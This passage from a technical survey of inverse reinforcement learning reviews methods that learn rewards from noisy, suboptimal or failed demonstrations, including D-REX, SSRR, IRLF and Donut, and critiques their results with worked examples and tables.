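D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this distorts the reward. Take three runs with increasing noise, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be their predicted returns. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and ask which r₂ minimises the ranking loss. Only two terms of the loss contain r₂:

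log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

The first term falls as r₂ drops further below r₁, and the second falls as r₂ rises further above r₃. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₃))

Both sides are the same function, so they are equal only when r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃, which means that

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

A run's predicted return depends on its rank, not its exact noise level. Chen and colleagues point out that a run with 1% noise and a run with 50% noise would get the same predicted return if each ranked between a clean run and a fully random one.

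This result assumes that training can set the three returns independently. In D-REX, each return is a sum of outputs from one network, so runs that visit similar states get similar returns. Suppose the reward is a weight w times speed, and the three runs average 1.00, 0.99 and 0 m/s. The middle run's predicted return is then 99% of the clean run's for every w, so the loss cannot move it to the midpoint. The network would need another feature that separates a clean run from one with 1% noise. A large network trained for long on few runs might do this by memorising them. The loss therefore pushes the middle return towards the midpoint, and a flexible network can get closer to it than a simple one.

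In the extreme case, with noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, Brown and colleagues' rule for discarding pairs drops the comparison between the 0% and 1% runs. The remaining comparisons rank both runs above the random one but don't rank them against each other.

The pressure could still matter for the evenly spaced noise levels that D-REX uses, because it favours a straight-line relation between noise and return. Chen and colleagues examined how return changes with noise by adding noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. In most cases, a little noise reduced return slightly, a moderate amount reduced it steeply, and further noise changed it little. An S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relation they attribute to D-REX. The comparison gave the curve an advantage, because they fitted its four free parameters to the true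 returns. They also used agents trained to convergence, whereas the method has to work with poor ones.

### Regressing a reward onto the noise-performance curve

Chen and colleagues' own method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with a numerical target for each run. It has four stages:

1. Run AIRL, the adversarial method with a separate reward term, on the suboptimal demonstrations. This yields an initial policy and an initial reward.
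2. Add noise to the initial policy at many levels, and score each run with the initial reward.
3. Fit a curve to these scores as a function of the noise level.
4. Train a new reward network so that its total over each run matches the curve at that run's noise level, then train a policy on the new reward.

The curve is a sigmoid with four parameters:

S(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here c sets the height of the drop, x₀ its position, k its direction and steepness, and y₀ the vertical offset. With c = 100, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, the target is 95 for a run without noise, 95 at 1% noise, 12 at 50% noise and 0 for a fully random run. Under the midpoint rule, both intermediate runs would have had a target of about 48.

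The fourth stage minimises the squared difference between the predicted return and S(ε). When Chen and colleagues train on snippets of 50 to 500 steps, they scale the target by the snippet's share of the whole run. Unlike a ranking, these targets fix the scale of the reward and the constant added to it. However, both depend on the initial reward, which AIRL learned by treating the suboptimal demonstrations as expert ones. The smooth curve filters out much of the error in individual scores, but it cannot correct the overall trend if the initial reward produces the wrong one.

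AIRL's reward is also unreliable on noisy runs, because AIRL trains it to separate the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour and nothing else. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to some of the learner's runs during this first stage, at rates from 5% to 25%. They multiply the learner's term in the discriminator loss by

π(a|s) / π_ε(a|s)

where π is the clean policy and π_ε the noisy one. An action that came from the noise, and that the clean policy would almost never take, then counts for very little. The states that the noise led to still count, so the reward network learns from a wider range of situations without treating the random actions as the learner's own.

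### SSRR's results

Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX on three MuJoCo tasks. For Hopper and Ant, they switched off the rule that ends an episode when the body falls. With the rule in place, a reward of one point per step would have correlated almost perfectly with the true return, so a high correlation would have proved little.

They also gave both methods noisy runs from each of three sources. The table shows how strongly the learned reward correlated with the true return, averaged over five datasets.

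| Task | Source of the noisy runs | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | Cloning | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | Cloning | 0.649 | 0.621 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |

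On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two methods were within about 0.08 of each other whenever they used the same runs. The source of the runs made a much larger difference on Hopper, where neither method learned anything useful from the clone, probably because the clone fell over early. Since the episode no longer ended, the clone would then lie on the ground at every noise level, and adding noise would barely worsen its performance.

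Ant is the exception. With runs from Noisy-AIRL, SSRR reached 0.970 and D-REX only 0.199, although D-REX did moderately well with runs from the clone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cloned runs happened to suit the ranking loss better, but they did not test this.

They then trained policies on the learned rewards. For each method, they used whichever of the five rewards correlated best with the true return. Choosing this way requires access to the hidden reward.

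| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on every task, and SSRR's returns were 1.8 to 2.1 times D-REX's. The table does not separate the regression's contribution from Noisy-AIRL's.

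### A table-tennis stroke

Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a real robot arm, which learned to return a table-tennis ball with topspin. A person guided the arm by hand through five strokes. All five returns narrowly cleared the net, with little speed or spin. A ball feeder delivered every ball the same way, and two cameras tracked the return.

The researchers added smooth random bumps to the arm's speed commands, from none at the lowest noise level to eight at the highest, and the strokes got clearly worse as the noise increased. They could not use uniformly random commands because this arm takes joint speeds as its input.

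| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 123 | 107 | 162 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 319 | 331 | 364 |

The learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. Chen and colleagues also report 40% more topspin, although they measured spin by downward acceleration, which rose by only 14%. That acceleration includes gravity, which is the same for every stroke, so the two figures agree if gravity accounts for about two-thirds of the demonstrations' acceleration.

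The SSRR averages come from ten successful strokes. The SSRR policy succeeded on 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL, but there is no success rate for the human demonstrator. The robot learned to hit harder than the demonstrator, but it may also have missed more often. Even so, this is the only test among the noise-based methods here in which a policy trained on the learned reward outperformed a human demonstrator on physical hardware.

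### Whether the shape of the curve matters

If the midpoint problem explained D-REX's weaker results, SSRR should depend on having the right curve. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, tested this by training AIRL once, reusing its policy, reward and noisy runs, and changing only the target curve. They replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential, each fitted to the initial reward's scores. On HalfCheetah, they also tried hand-picked curves. The table gives average true returns over three runs. The demonstrations scored 1,130 on Hopper and 1,085 on HalfCheetah.

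| Target curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,917 | 1,149 | 3,376 |
| Straight line | 2,447 | 821 | 4,947 |
| Quadratic | 1,630 | 775 | 2,521 |
| Exponential | 2,529 | 476 | 2,046 |

The sigmoid had no clear advantage. The best result on HalfCheetah came from the hand-picked straight line, whose target is 1 − ε. With evenly spaced noise levels, this line puts every middle return halfway between its neighbours, which is what Chen and colleagues had criticised in D-REX. Avoiding this spacing is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that SSRR did better than D-REX.

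These averages are rough, since the three HalfCheetah runs with the fitted sigmoid returned 1,727, 2,419 and −699. In all the fitted HalfCheetah runs, the learned reward correlated with the true return at 0.91 or higher, yet some of the resulting policies had negative returns. So the high correlations in Chen and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than they appear.

Removing the noise levels made the policies much worse. When Cui and colleagues trained the new reward to match the initial AIRL scores directly, the policies returned about 1,000 on Hopper and around −300 on HalfCheetah. They conclude that the essential part of both D-REX and SSRR is the constraint that noisier runs are worse.

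Cui and colleagues' own method, Aux-AIRL, adds this constraint to AIRL's training as an extra loss and skips the later stages. It scored 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for plain AIRL. Plain AIRL already beat the HalfCheetah demonstration by a wide margin, so the noise doesn't account for all of the improvement over the demonstrator in these experiments. They acknowledge that the extra loss conflicts with AIRL's aim of imitating the demonstrations, and that all their tasks reward running faster, which makes extrapolation easy.

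### Using the distance between noise levels

Li and colleagues keep the ranking loss and add information about the size of each noise gap. Their assumption that returns differ in proportion to the distance between policies becomes simple here, because they measure the distance between two noisy copies of one clone as |ε₁ − ε₂|. They support the assumption with a theorem that bounds the difference in expected return by

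2 r_max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest distance between the policies in any state)

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. An upper bound cannot establish proportionality, since two very different policies may earn the same return. This bound is also too loose to say anything about the noise levels in use. Two discounted returns can never differ by more than 2 r_max / (1 − γ), so the theorem adds information only when the distance is below 1 − γ. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, that means a noise gap below 0.01, and Li and colleagues spaced their levels 0.05 apart.

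Their network converts five consecutive states at a time into vectors and computes the rewards from them. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors for two snippets together or pushes them apart, depending on the similarity of their noise levels, 1 − |ε₁ − ε₂|. This lines the vectors up by noise level, and the ranking loss determines which end is better. They chose the contrastive loss over predicting return differences directly because they had no principled way to set the scale of those differences.

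| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | SSRR | Ranking loss with the new network | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,129 | 579 | 1,724 | 1,991 | 1,898 | 4,956 |
| Hopper | 1,319 | 1,242 | 1,316 | 1,477 | 1,421 | 2,073 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the distance information, as the last two columns show. This fits the good result Cui and colleagues got with the target 1 − ε. Both use the amount of noise linearly, without estimating how performance actually declines.

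Li and colleagues' method is sensitive to the number of states the network reads. On HalfCheetah, the return was 3,923 with one state, 4,956 with five and 2,884 with ten. They attribute the drop at ten states to overfitting. They also added the simulator's control penalty to the learned reward, as in the T-REX experiments, so the agent again received part of the true reward.

### Degrading the learner instead of its actions

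Random actions produce a limited range of bad behaviour. On HalfCheetah, a random policy stays roughly where it is, while a policy that runs backwards scores lower. In the Atari experiments, D-REX's noisy runs did not lead the learned reward to penalise inactivity, so some agents sat at the start screen and collected a small learned reward for staying alive. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings of an idle player at the bottom of the ranking, which they admit brings in some knowledge of the task.

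In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) looked for other ways to make a policy worse. Their method, systematic self-supervised reward regression (S3RR), trains AIRL several times under increasingly poor conditions and treats each resulting policy as one level of degradation. They tried three ways to worsen the conditions: fewer demonstrations (from ten down to one), fewer network layers (from five down to one), and a stronger penalty on the size of the policy's weights. The rest of the procedure is the same as in SSRR, but the first stage takes more computation as the number of levels grows.

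The table gives the correlation between learned reward and true return, followed by the return of the trained policy. The SSRR figures come from the earlier experiments, which used different demonstrations.

| Task | Best demonstration | Fewer demonstrations | Smaller networks | Weight penalty | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,246 | 0.936 / 573 | 0.977 / 4,968 | 0.996 / 8,022 | 0.941 / 2,853 |
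| Ant | 1,559 | 0.941 / 956 | 0.816 / 944 | 0.741 / 952 | 0.970 / 3,944 |

With the weight penalty, the agent scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration on HalfCheetah. On Ant, all three variants scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298. The Ant benchmark gives about one point per step for staying upright, and a run lasts 1,000 steps, so these agents may have done little more than stand still.

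A handicap does not reliably make a policy worse, which may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the AIRL policy performed well with a weight penalty of 1 or 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. S3RR would have ranked the policy with the largest penalty last, although it performed well. Chen and colleagues argue that no single kind of degradation is likely to suit every task. The user therefore has to pick one, and the correlations needed to check that choice can't be computed without the hidden reward.

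### Errors that noise does not imitate

Noise often occurs at moments when it makes no difference. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration, when a random action has almost no effect on performance. Snippets from such moments are ranked even though they don't really differ in quality. This mostly wastes data, because the reward network is given similar states on both sides of the comparison. Mislabelled pairs are more harmful, but the ranking loss can tolerate some of them, as Brown and colleagues found with T-REX.

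At other moments, a single random action decides the outcome. A gripper that opens slightly early drops the cup, and a lucky jolt may push a peg into its hole. *PROF* (2025) addresses this problem in a different setting, where a language model writes several candidate reward functions as code. The framework chooses among them by checking how often each scores expert demonstrations above other recorded runs and noisy copies. It leaves the last step of each noisy copy unchanged because noise there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse. This protects the label when the final step decides the outcome, but not when an earlier step does.

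The method also fails when the clone is close to random. Brown and colleagues count 90% wrong actions for a clone with β = 0.1 without noise and 100% with full noise, so the ranking compares runs that are nearly all alike. This can happen even with a good demonstrator, because the clone may be much worse. Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games of capture-the-flag between simulated boats, and the human side won 47. A clone trained on the boats' low-level steering won only 2 of 100 games against the same opponent.

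Crowley and colleagues then trained a clone to choose among seven ready-made behaviours, such as "attack" and "guard", instead of steering directions. The clone won 99 of 100 games. Adding noise now means picking a behaviour at random, which resembles a bad decision more than imprecise steering. Their method, SPLASH, also discards any pair in which the noisier run had the better score or result. Another loss term makes the reward higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost game.

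With these changes, the learned reward followed the true score more closely than D-REX's did, including on runs better than any in the training data. But Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on it. The boats they tested on a real river ran the cloned policy, and finished with one win, one loss and one draw. SPLASH also gives up part of D-REX's main advantage, because its pruning step needs a formula for the score, and anyone who can write that formula already knows part of the reward.

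Consistent bad habits are the hardest case. Pan and colleagues note that people who make mistakes still do better than chance. Their mistakes have a structure, which noise destroys along with their skill. Suppose the slow runner always crouches. As noise increases, the clone loses both its speed and its crouch, so the higher-ranked runs have more of both. If the two features decline in proportion, any pair of weights with a positive sum fits the ranking equally well. In a linear model with features on the same scale, weight decay, a penalty on large weights that D-REX also uses, would give the two features equal weights. The agent would then get as much reward for crouching more deeply as for running faster.

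Extrapolating from such a habit can be worse than imitating it. If a person swings a robot arm too wide, a clone of that person will swing it equally wide, but an agent trained on the D-REX reward may swing it wider than anyone demonstrated. A second person with a tighter swing could provide the missing comparison, but D-REX would train one clone on both people's runs and never rank one person's runs above the other's.

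## Learning from failed attempts

D-REX generates poor demonstrations by adding noise to a cloned policy. People also produce poor demonstrations while learning a task, but researchers usually throw those recordings away. Labelling each attempt as a success or failure gives a two-level ranking. This can take very little effort, since a sensor or physics engine can often detect, for example, whether a gripper is holding a cup. Real failures also contain consistent mistakes that random noise would destroy.

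Comparing failed attempts with successful ones can reveal the mistake. If every attempt failed, the data show some behaviors to avoid but not in which direction to change them.

### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum entropy IRL to use both groups. They note that failures accumulate whenever a person learns by trial and error, and that failing on purpose may be easier than succeeding. Their method, IRLF, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let f_S and f_F be the average feature totals of the successful and failed runs, and f_π those of the learner's policy. The problem is to maximise

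H(π) + w·z − (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to f_π = f_S and f_π − f_F = z. H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, and the first constraint is the usual matching condition. The vector z is the gap between the learner and the failures, and w·z gives credit for making it large. The last term stops w from growing without limit. For a given gap the best choice is w = z/λ, which turns the last two terms into ‖z‖²/(2λ). The learner therefore gets credit for its squared distance from the failures, whichever direction that distance lies in.

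The solution has two weight vectors, θ_S for the successes and θ_F for the failures, and the reward uses their sum. The update rule, as Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, is

θ_S ← θ_S − α(f_π − f_S)

θ_F = (f_π − f_F) / λ

where α is a learning rate. Each round computes the best policy for the current reward, measures its feature averages and applies both formulas. The changes to θ_S add up over the rounds, while θ_F starts afresh each time. The constant λ begins large and shrinks to a set minimum. Osa and colleagues explain that this puts the emphasis on the successes first and on the failures later.

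An example with two features shows why the order matters. A robot arm carries a cup across a table. Progress is the fraction of the distance covered, and collision is 1 if the arm hits something. Successes average 0.9 for progress and 0 for collision, while failures average 0.9 and 1. An untrained learner averages 0.2 and 0.5.

| Stage | λ | Learner's averages | θ_F for progress | θ_F for collision |
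|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Start, with λ already small | 1 | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| End | 1 | 0.9, 0 | 0 | −1 |

By the end of training, the failures add a penalty for collisions but do not change how progress is scored, because the learner by then makes as much progress as the failed runs did. At the start, the same formula penalises progress more heavily than collisions. A large initial λ keeps this early error small while training adjusts θ_S to favour progress.

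### How much the failures change

The failures end up having surprisingly little influence under the update rule. θ_S stops changing only when the learner's averages match those of the successes, which is also where ordinary maximum entropy IRL stops, so θ_S has to offset whatever θ_F adds.

In the runner model with speeds from 0 to 5 m/s, suppose that runs averaging 1.5 m/s count as successes and runs averaging 0.5 m/s as failures. With λ = 4, θ_F settles at (1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25, which rewards speed. But θ_S settles at about −0.78, so the total is −0.53, exactly what the successes alone would have given. The learned reward still penalises speed. A ranking loss applied to the same two groups would give speed a positive weight.

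Failures can still speed up training, which matters if it ends before converging. They can also determine weights that the successes do not, such as the penalty for hitting an obstacle that the learner never meets when it starts where the successful runs did. This fits the results of Shiarlis and colleagues. On both simulated and real-robot data, IRLF converged faster than the version without failures and generalised better, especially when there were few successful demonstrations.

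Weights that only the failures determine can get the wrong sign, because IRLF rewards distance from the failed runs in either direction. Suppose the collision feature counts hits, the failed runs hit the obstacle once each, and an untrained learner hits it three times. The learner's count minus the failed runs' count is then positive, so θ_F rewards collisions. If the successes provide no information about that obstacle, no other term corrects the sign.

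IRLF also needs a list of features, and the version with the update rule above needs the transition probabilities between states to recompute the policy each round. Both are reasonable requirements for a grid but hard to meet for a robot hand.

### A Bayesian version for continuous control

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removed both requirements. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate, and gives more probability to rewards under which the demonstrated actions look good. The reward is again a weighted sum, ω·φ(s), but a neural network learns the features φ.

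Let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. If a demonstrated action a is optimal, then for every alternative a′

ω·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Each inequality rules out half of the possible weight vectors, leaving what Xie and colleagues call a half-space. Suppose one action leads to totals of 3 for progress and 0 for collision, and an alternative leads to 3 and 1. The differences are 0 and −1, so the inequality requires only that the weight on collision not be positive, and it doesn't constrain the weight on progress because both actions have the same progress total.

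Reversing every inequality for the failed runs would be a mistake, since most of the actions in a failed grasp may be fine. Xie and colleagues use the half-spaces for a softer comparison. In the states that the demonstrators visited, they work out the half-spaces that the demonstrated actions imply, and those that the current policy's own actions imply. They then compute

ΔU = similarity on the successes − similarity on the failures

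The similarity of two half-spaces depends on the angle between their boundaries. It is 1 if they keep the same side of the same boundary and 0 if they keep opposite sides. ΔU is large when the policy chooses like the successful demonstrators and unlike the failed ones. The probability of a reward r is then proportional to

exp(α ΣQ + β ΔU) × P(r)

where ΣQ is the total value under r of the actions in all the demonstrations, failed ones included, P(r) is the prior, and α and β are constants. The search for a good reward has four steps:

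1. Make a small random change to the weights ω.
2. Check whether the successful demonstrators' actions now look better than the policy's own in any state.
3. If they do, retrain the policy and the feature networks by reinforcement learning.
4. Accept or reject the change, with odds that depend on the probability of the new reward relative to the old.

ΔU stays near zero early in training, so Xie and colleagues also tried a variant that adds a multiple of its absolute value to the exponent. The multiplier starts at 1,000 and falls to 100, the value of β. Once it equals β, a negative ΔU cancels out and the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL. At the start, a ΔU of −0.1 adds 90 to the exponent and a ΔU of +0.1 adds 110, so resembling the failures raises the exponent nearly as much as resembling the successes.

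The test was a grasping task in virtual reality. People used hand controllers to steer the gripper of a simulated Baxter robot, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp succeeded. They made 120 attempts on box-shaped objects, of which 33 failed, and 120 on mugs, of which 44 failed. The learner received the positions of the wrist and two fingertips, and controlled the gripper's movement and opening. The table gives the error for data with two successes to every failure. This error compares the rewards along the learner's grasps with those along successful human grasps.

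| Method | Uses failures | Boxes | Mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL with failures, variant | Yes | 0.72% | 2.44% |
| Bayesian IRL with failures | Yes | 0.78% | 3.12% |
| Semi-supervised IRL | Yes | 1.15% | 5.19% |
| Gaussian process IRL | No | 3.65% | 6.29% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | No | 3.99% | 5.77% |
| Bayesian IRL | No | 7.15% | 8.42% |

The three methods that use failures have the lowest errors, but it is less clear that the failures are the reason. ΔU also contains a new term for the successes, which Xie and colleagues did not test separately. When they held the total number of demonstrations fixed, both versions of their method did better on mugs with two successes per failure than with four. But ordinary Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL, which don't use the failures, improved as well, so the extra failures can't explain the change.

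The error is also an incomplete measure of good grasping, because Xie and colleagues built the reference reward from the successful demonstrations. The reward is 0.02 for positions in the region where those runs ended, 0.01 elsewhere in the region they passed through, and −0.01 outside it, so an agent that found a better grasp somewhere else would score worse.

### When every attempt failed

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treat demonstrations by a person who cannot do the task at all as examples of what not to do. A robot that only avoided those motions would have almost everything else left to try, so their method also keeps the robot's attempts close to the demonstrations.

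Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, assume that the person is trying to do the task and to correct earlier failures. The robot should therefore copy the parts where all the failed attempts agree, because the person is probably right there. Where the attempts disagree, the person was probably wrong each time, and the spread suggests how far the robot should explore.

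The controller chooses a velocity for each position. Ordinary imitation fits a mixture of Gaussians to the demonstrated velocities and follows the mean. Grollman and Billard replace each Gaussian with a distribution that has a dip in the middle, which they call a Donut:

Donut(v) = 2 N(v; μ, Σ/a²) − N(v; μ, Σ/b²), with a < b

It subtracts a narrow Gaussian from twice a wide one with the same mean μ. The constants a and b depend on an exploration level

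ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V)

where V is the variance of the demonstrated velocities at that position. When the attempts agree, ε is near 0, the dip disappears and the robot follows the mean. As ε approaches 1, the probability at the mean falls to zero and the peaks move outwards, to three standard deviations on either side in one of their examples. The robot always takes a most likely velocity. If the trial fails, it adds the trial to the data, refits the mixture and tries again.

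In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2012) tested this on a real robot with two single-joint tasks. In the flip-up task, the robot strikes a foam block from below to stand it on end. The block falls back if it gets too little momentum and topples over if it gets too much. In the basket task, the robot uses a catapult to throw a ball into a basket on the wall. Each learning run began with two failed attempts that a person had made by guiding the arm.

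Without a score for its attempts, the robot succeeded after an average of 4.2 attempts on flip-up and 6.7 on basket. Grollman and Billard then gave the robot a numerical reward for near misses and compared their method with PoWER, an algorithm that averages earlier attempts in proportion to their reward and adds the same amount of noise throughout. The table gives the mean number of attempts before success, with standard deviations.

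| Learner | Flip-up | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, with reward | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

The Donut's averages are only a little better than PoWER's, but its results vary much less, which Grollman and Billard attribute to exploring only where the attempts disagree. The reward made no visible difference to the Donut. The samples are small, with ten sets of demonstrations for flip-up and three for basket.

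The Donut does not use useful information about how each attempt failed. Suppose the right speed is 2 m/s, and one attempt was too slow at 1 m/s and another too fast at 3 m/s. A single Gaussian fitted to these attempts has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, which gives ε = 0.5 and puts the Donut's peaks at about 1.03 and 2.97 m/s. The robot would try almost exactly the speeds that had failed, and the right speed would lie in the dip between the peaks, even though knowing which attempt was too slow and which too fast should make it easier to find. If both attempts were too slow, one of the two peaks would be in the right direction, but the robot could not tell which.

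### More than one joint

With one joint, the robot never strays far from positions that the person has visited. With two, it soon reaches positions where the fitted velocities mean little. Grollman and Billard therefore moved the search from velocities to the parameters of a whole attempt, such as where to place a golf ball and how hard to hit it. Their second distribution, the MultiDonut, is one broad Gaussian over the parameters with a hole at each failed attempt:

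P(x) ∝ N(x) × Πₖ (1 − exp(−dₖ²/2))

where dₖ is the distance from x to failed attempt k. Each factor is zero at a failure and close to one far from it.

They tested it in simulation on failed attempts by six people, each identified by a letter. The table gives the average number of trials before success on one of the harder tasks, where only one setting was right. The last column shows a simple baseline that searches around the person's final failed attempt and ignores the positions of the earlier ones.

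| Person | Gaussian without holes | Gaussian with holes | Search near last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| G | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| M | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| K | 446 | 135 | 51 |
| J | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| D | 147 | 80 | 45 |

The holes helped for four people and made the search much longer for the other two. The simple baseline did best for four of the six. Grollman and Billard conclude that a person's progress is a better guide than the locations of their failures, and suggest an observer could grade each trial as better, worse or no change. T-REX also uses progress, which it extracts from the order of practice.

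A later test on hardware was more encouraging. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013) used the MultiDonut to teach a robot table tennis from failed attempts in a very noisy setting. The robot learned faster from the failures than from a random strategy, especially with more parameters, and became more reliable than any individual demonstrator.

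### When most of a failed attempt is correct

Xie and colleagues observe that failed grasps usually differ from successful ones at only a few critical points, often in the last few steps, when the fingers close slightly off a stable position. If a grasp takes 100 steps and goes wrong in the last 5, 95% of the failed recording shows correct behaviour. A method that pushes the learner away from the whole recording mostly teaches it to avoid correct behaviour.

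This objection applies most strongly to methods that reward an agent simply for differing from failures. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a discriminator to measure how much the agent's behaviour differs from recorded failures, and use that difference as a reward at every step. They report results competitive with existing methods on tasks whose own rewards are sparse. In the grasping example, though, such a reward would discourage the 95 good steps along with the 5 bad ones, and the task's own reward would have to offset this.

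Comparing failures with successes helps because whatever they share cancels out. IRLF compares averages over whole runs, which can hide a brief mistake. If the fingers are 10 mm off for 5 of 100 steps, the average offset differs by only 0.5 mm. Xie and colleagues derive their half-spaces from individual steps, which keeps more of this detail, but ΔU then averages over all the half-spaces.

The Donut locates the mistake where people's attempts differ. This works if people vary their attempts where they are unsure, but fails if everyone makes the same mistake, because the robot treats agreement as a sign of correctness. It also wastes trials when people vary for harmless reasons, such as approaching a cup from either side.

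Two works from 2026 learn from only some of the failure data. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, select whole failed demonstrations that are close to succeeding. They start from ACT, a standard imitation policy that predicts a sequence of actions from camera images and joint angles. They give each demonstration its own small learned vector, which shifts the network's attention weights. These weights determine which parts of its internal sequence the network uses. An extra loss makes the attention differ between successes and failures. When the robot acts, it uses the vector of the successful demonstration whose first image most resembles the current scene.

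Miyamoto and colleagues also use the vectors to score failures. For each failed run, they replace its vector with those of the successful runs and measure how much the attention changes. A small change suggests a near miss. They tested this on a simulated arm that lifts a cube, using 50 successful and 50 failed human demonstrations. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs of 100 trials each.

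| Training data | ACT | ACT with vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| All 50 failures added | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| 10 random failures added | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 10 failures closest to success added | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 10 middling failures added | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| 10 failures furthest from success added | 70.4% | 71.8% |

Ten well-chosen failures did about as well as all fifty. The difference between the closest and the middling failures is well within the variation between training runs, so the practical benefit comes from leaving out the failures that look nothing like a success. The gains are modest, and nearly half of the improvement from 71.0% to 77.8% came from the vectors before any failures were added. The scoring also takes a lot of computation because it requires first training on all the data several times.

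The other approach traces failures to individual decisions. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) converts each trajectory's rank into a weight for every decision in it, and separately scores how critical each decision was by comparing what experts and non-experts do. Islam then fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, using observed failures as the worse side of each comparison. A decision that experts and non-experts make alike should therefore count for little, even in a failed run.

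On three sets of hospital records and one from a tutoring system, this method, CCHAL, outperformed its predecessor, which weighted whole trajectories. Islam also found that adding poor trajectories without ranking them made the earlier method worse. Each patient or student record contains far fewer decisions than a robot controller makes in a minute, so it is unclear whether the same weighting can identify five bad steps in a grasp.

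### Which methods learn a cost

| Method | What it needs | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| IRLF | Success labels, a list of features and a model of the dynamics | Reward and policy |
| Bayesian IRL with failures | Success labels and a simulator | Reward and policy |
| Donut and MultiDonut | Failures that vary where they are wrong, repeated trials and a way to recognise success | Policy |
| Miyamoto and colleagues | Success labels and enough successes to imitate | Policy |
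| CCHAL | Ranked trajectories, including failures | Reward and policy |

The distinction matters for extrapolation, which relies on a learned reward. Neither IRLF nor the Bayesian method aims to outperform the successful demonstrations. IRLF matches their average, and Xie and colleagues scored their agents on resemblance to them. Success labels don't show how to improve on a success, because they don't distinguish a clumsy grasp from a graceful one. The clearest improvement over the demonstrator came from Grollman and Billard's robot, which started from two failed attempts and learned to stand the block on end without estimating what the person was trying to achieve.

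## What imperfect behaviour can determine about the cost

Each method described so far adds confidence scores, rankings, noise, or labels for success and failure to the demonstrations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some addition is necessary, because even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot separate its goal from its errors in pursuing it. A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Later researchers have worked out how much of the reward some kinds of added information determine.

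### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π can explain it by any pair for which p(R) = π. Knowing π doesn't rule out any reward, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

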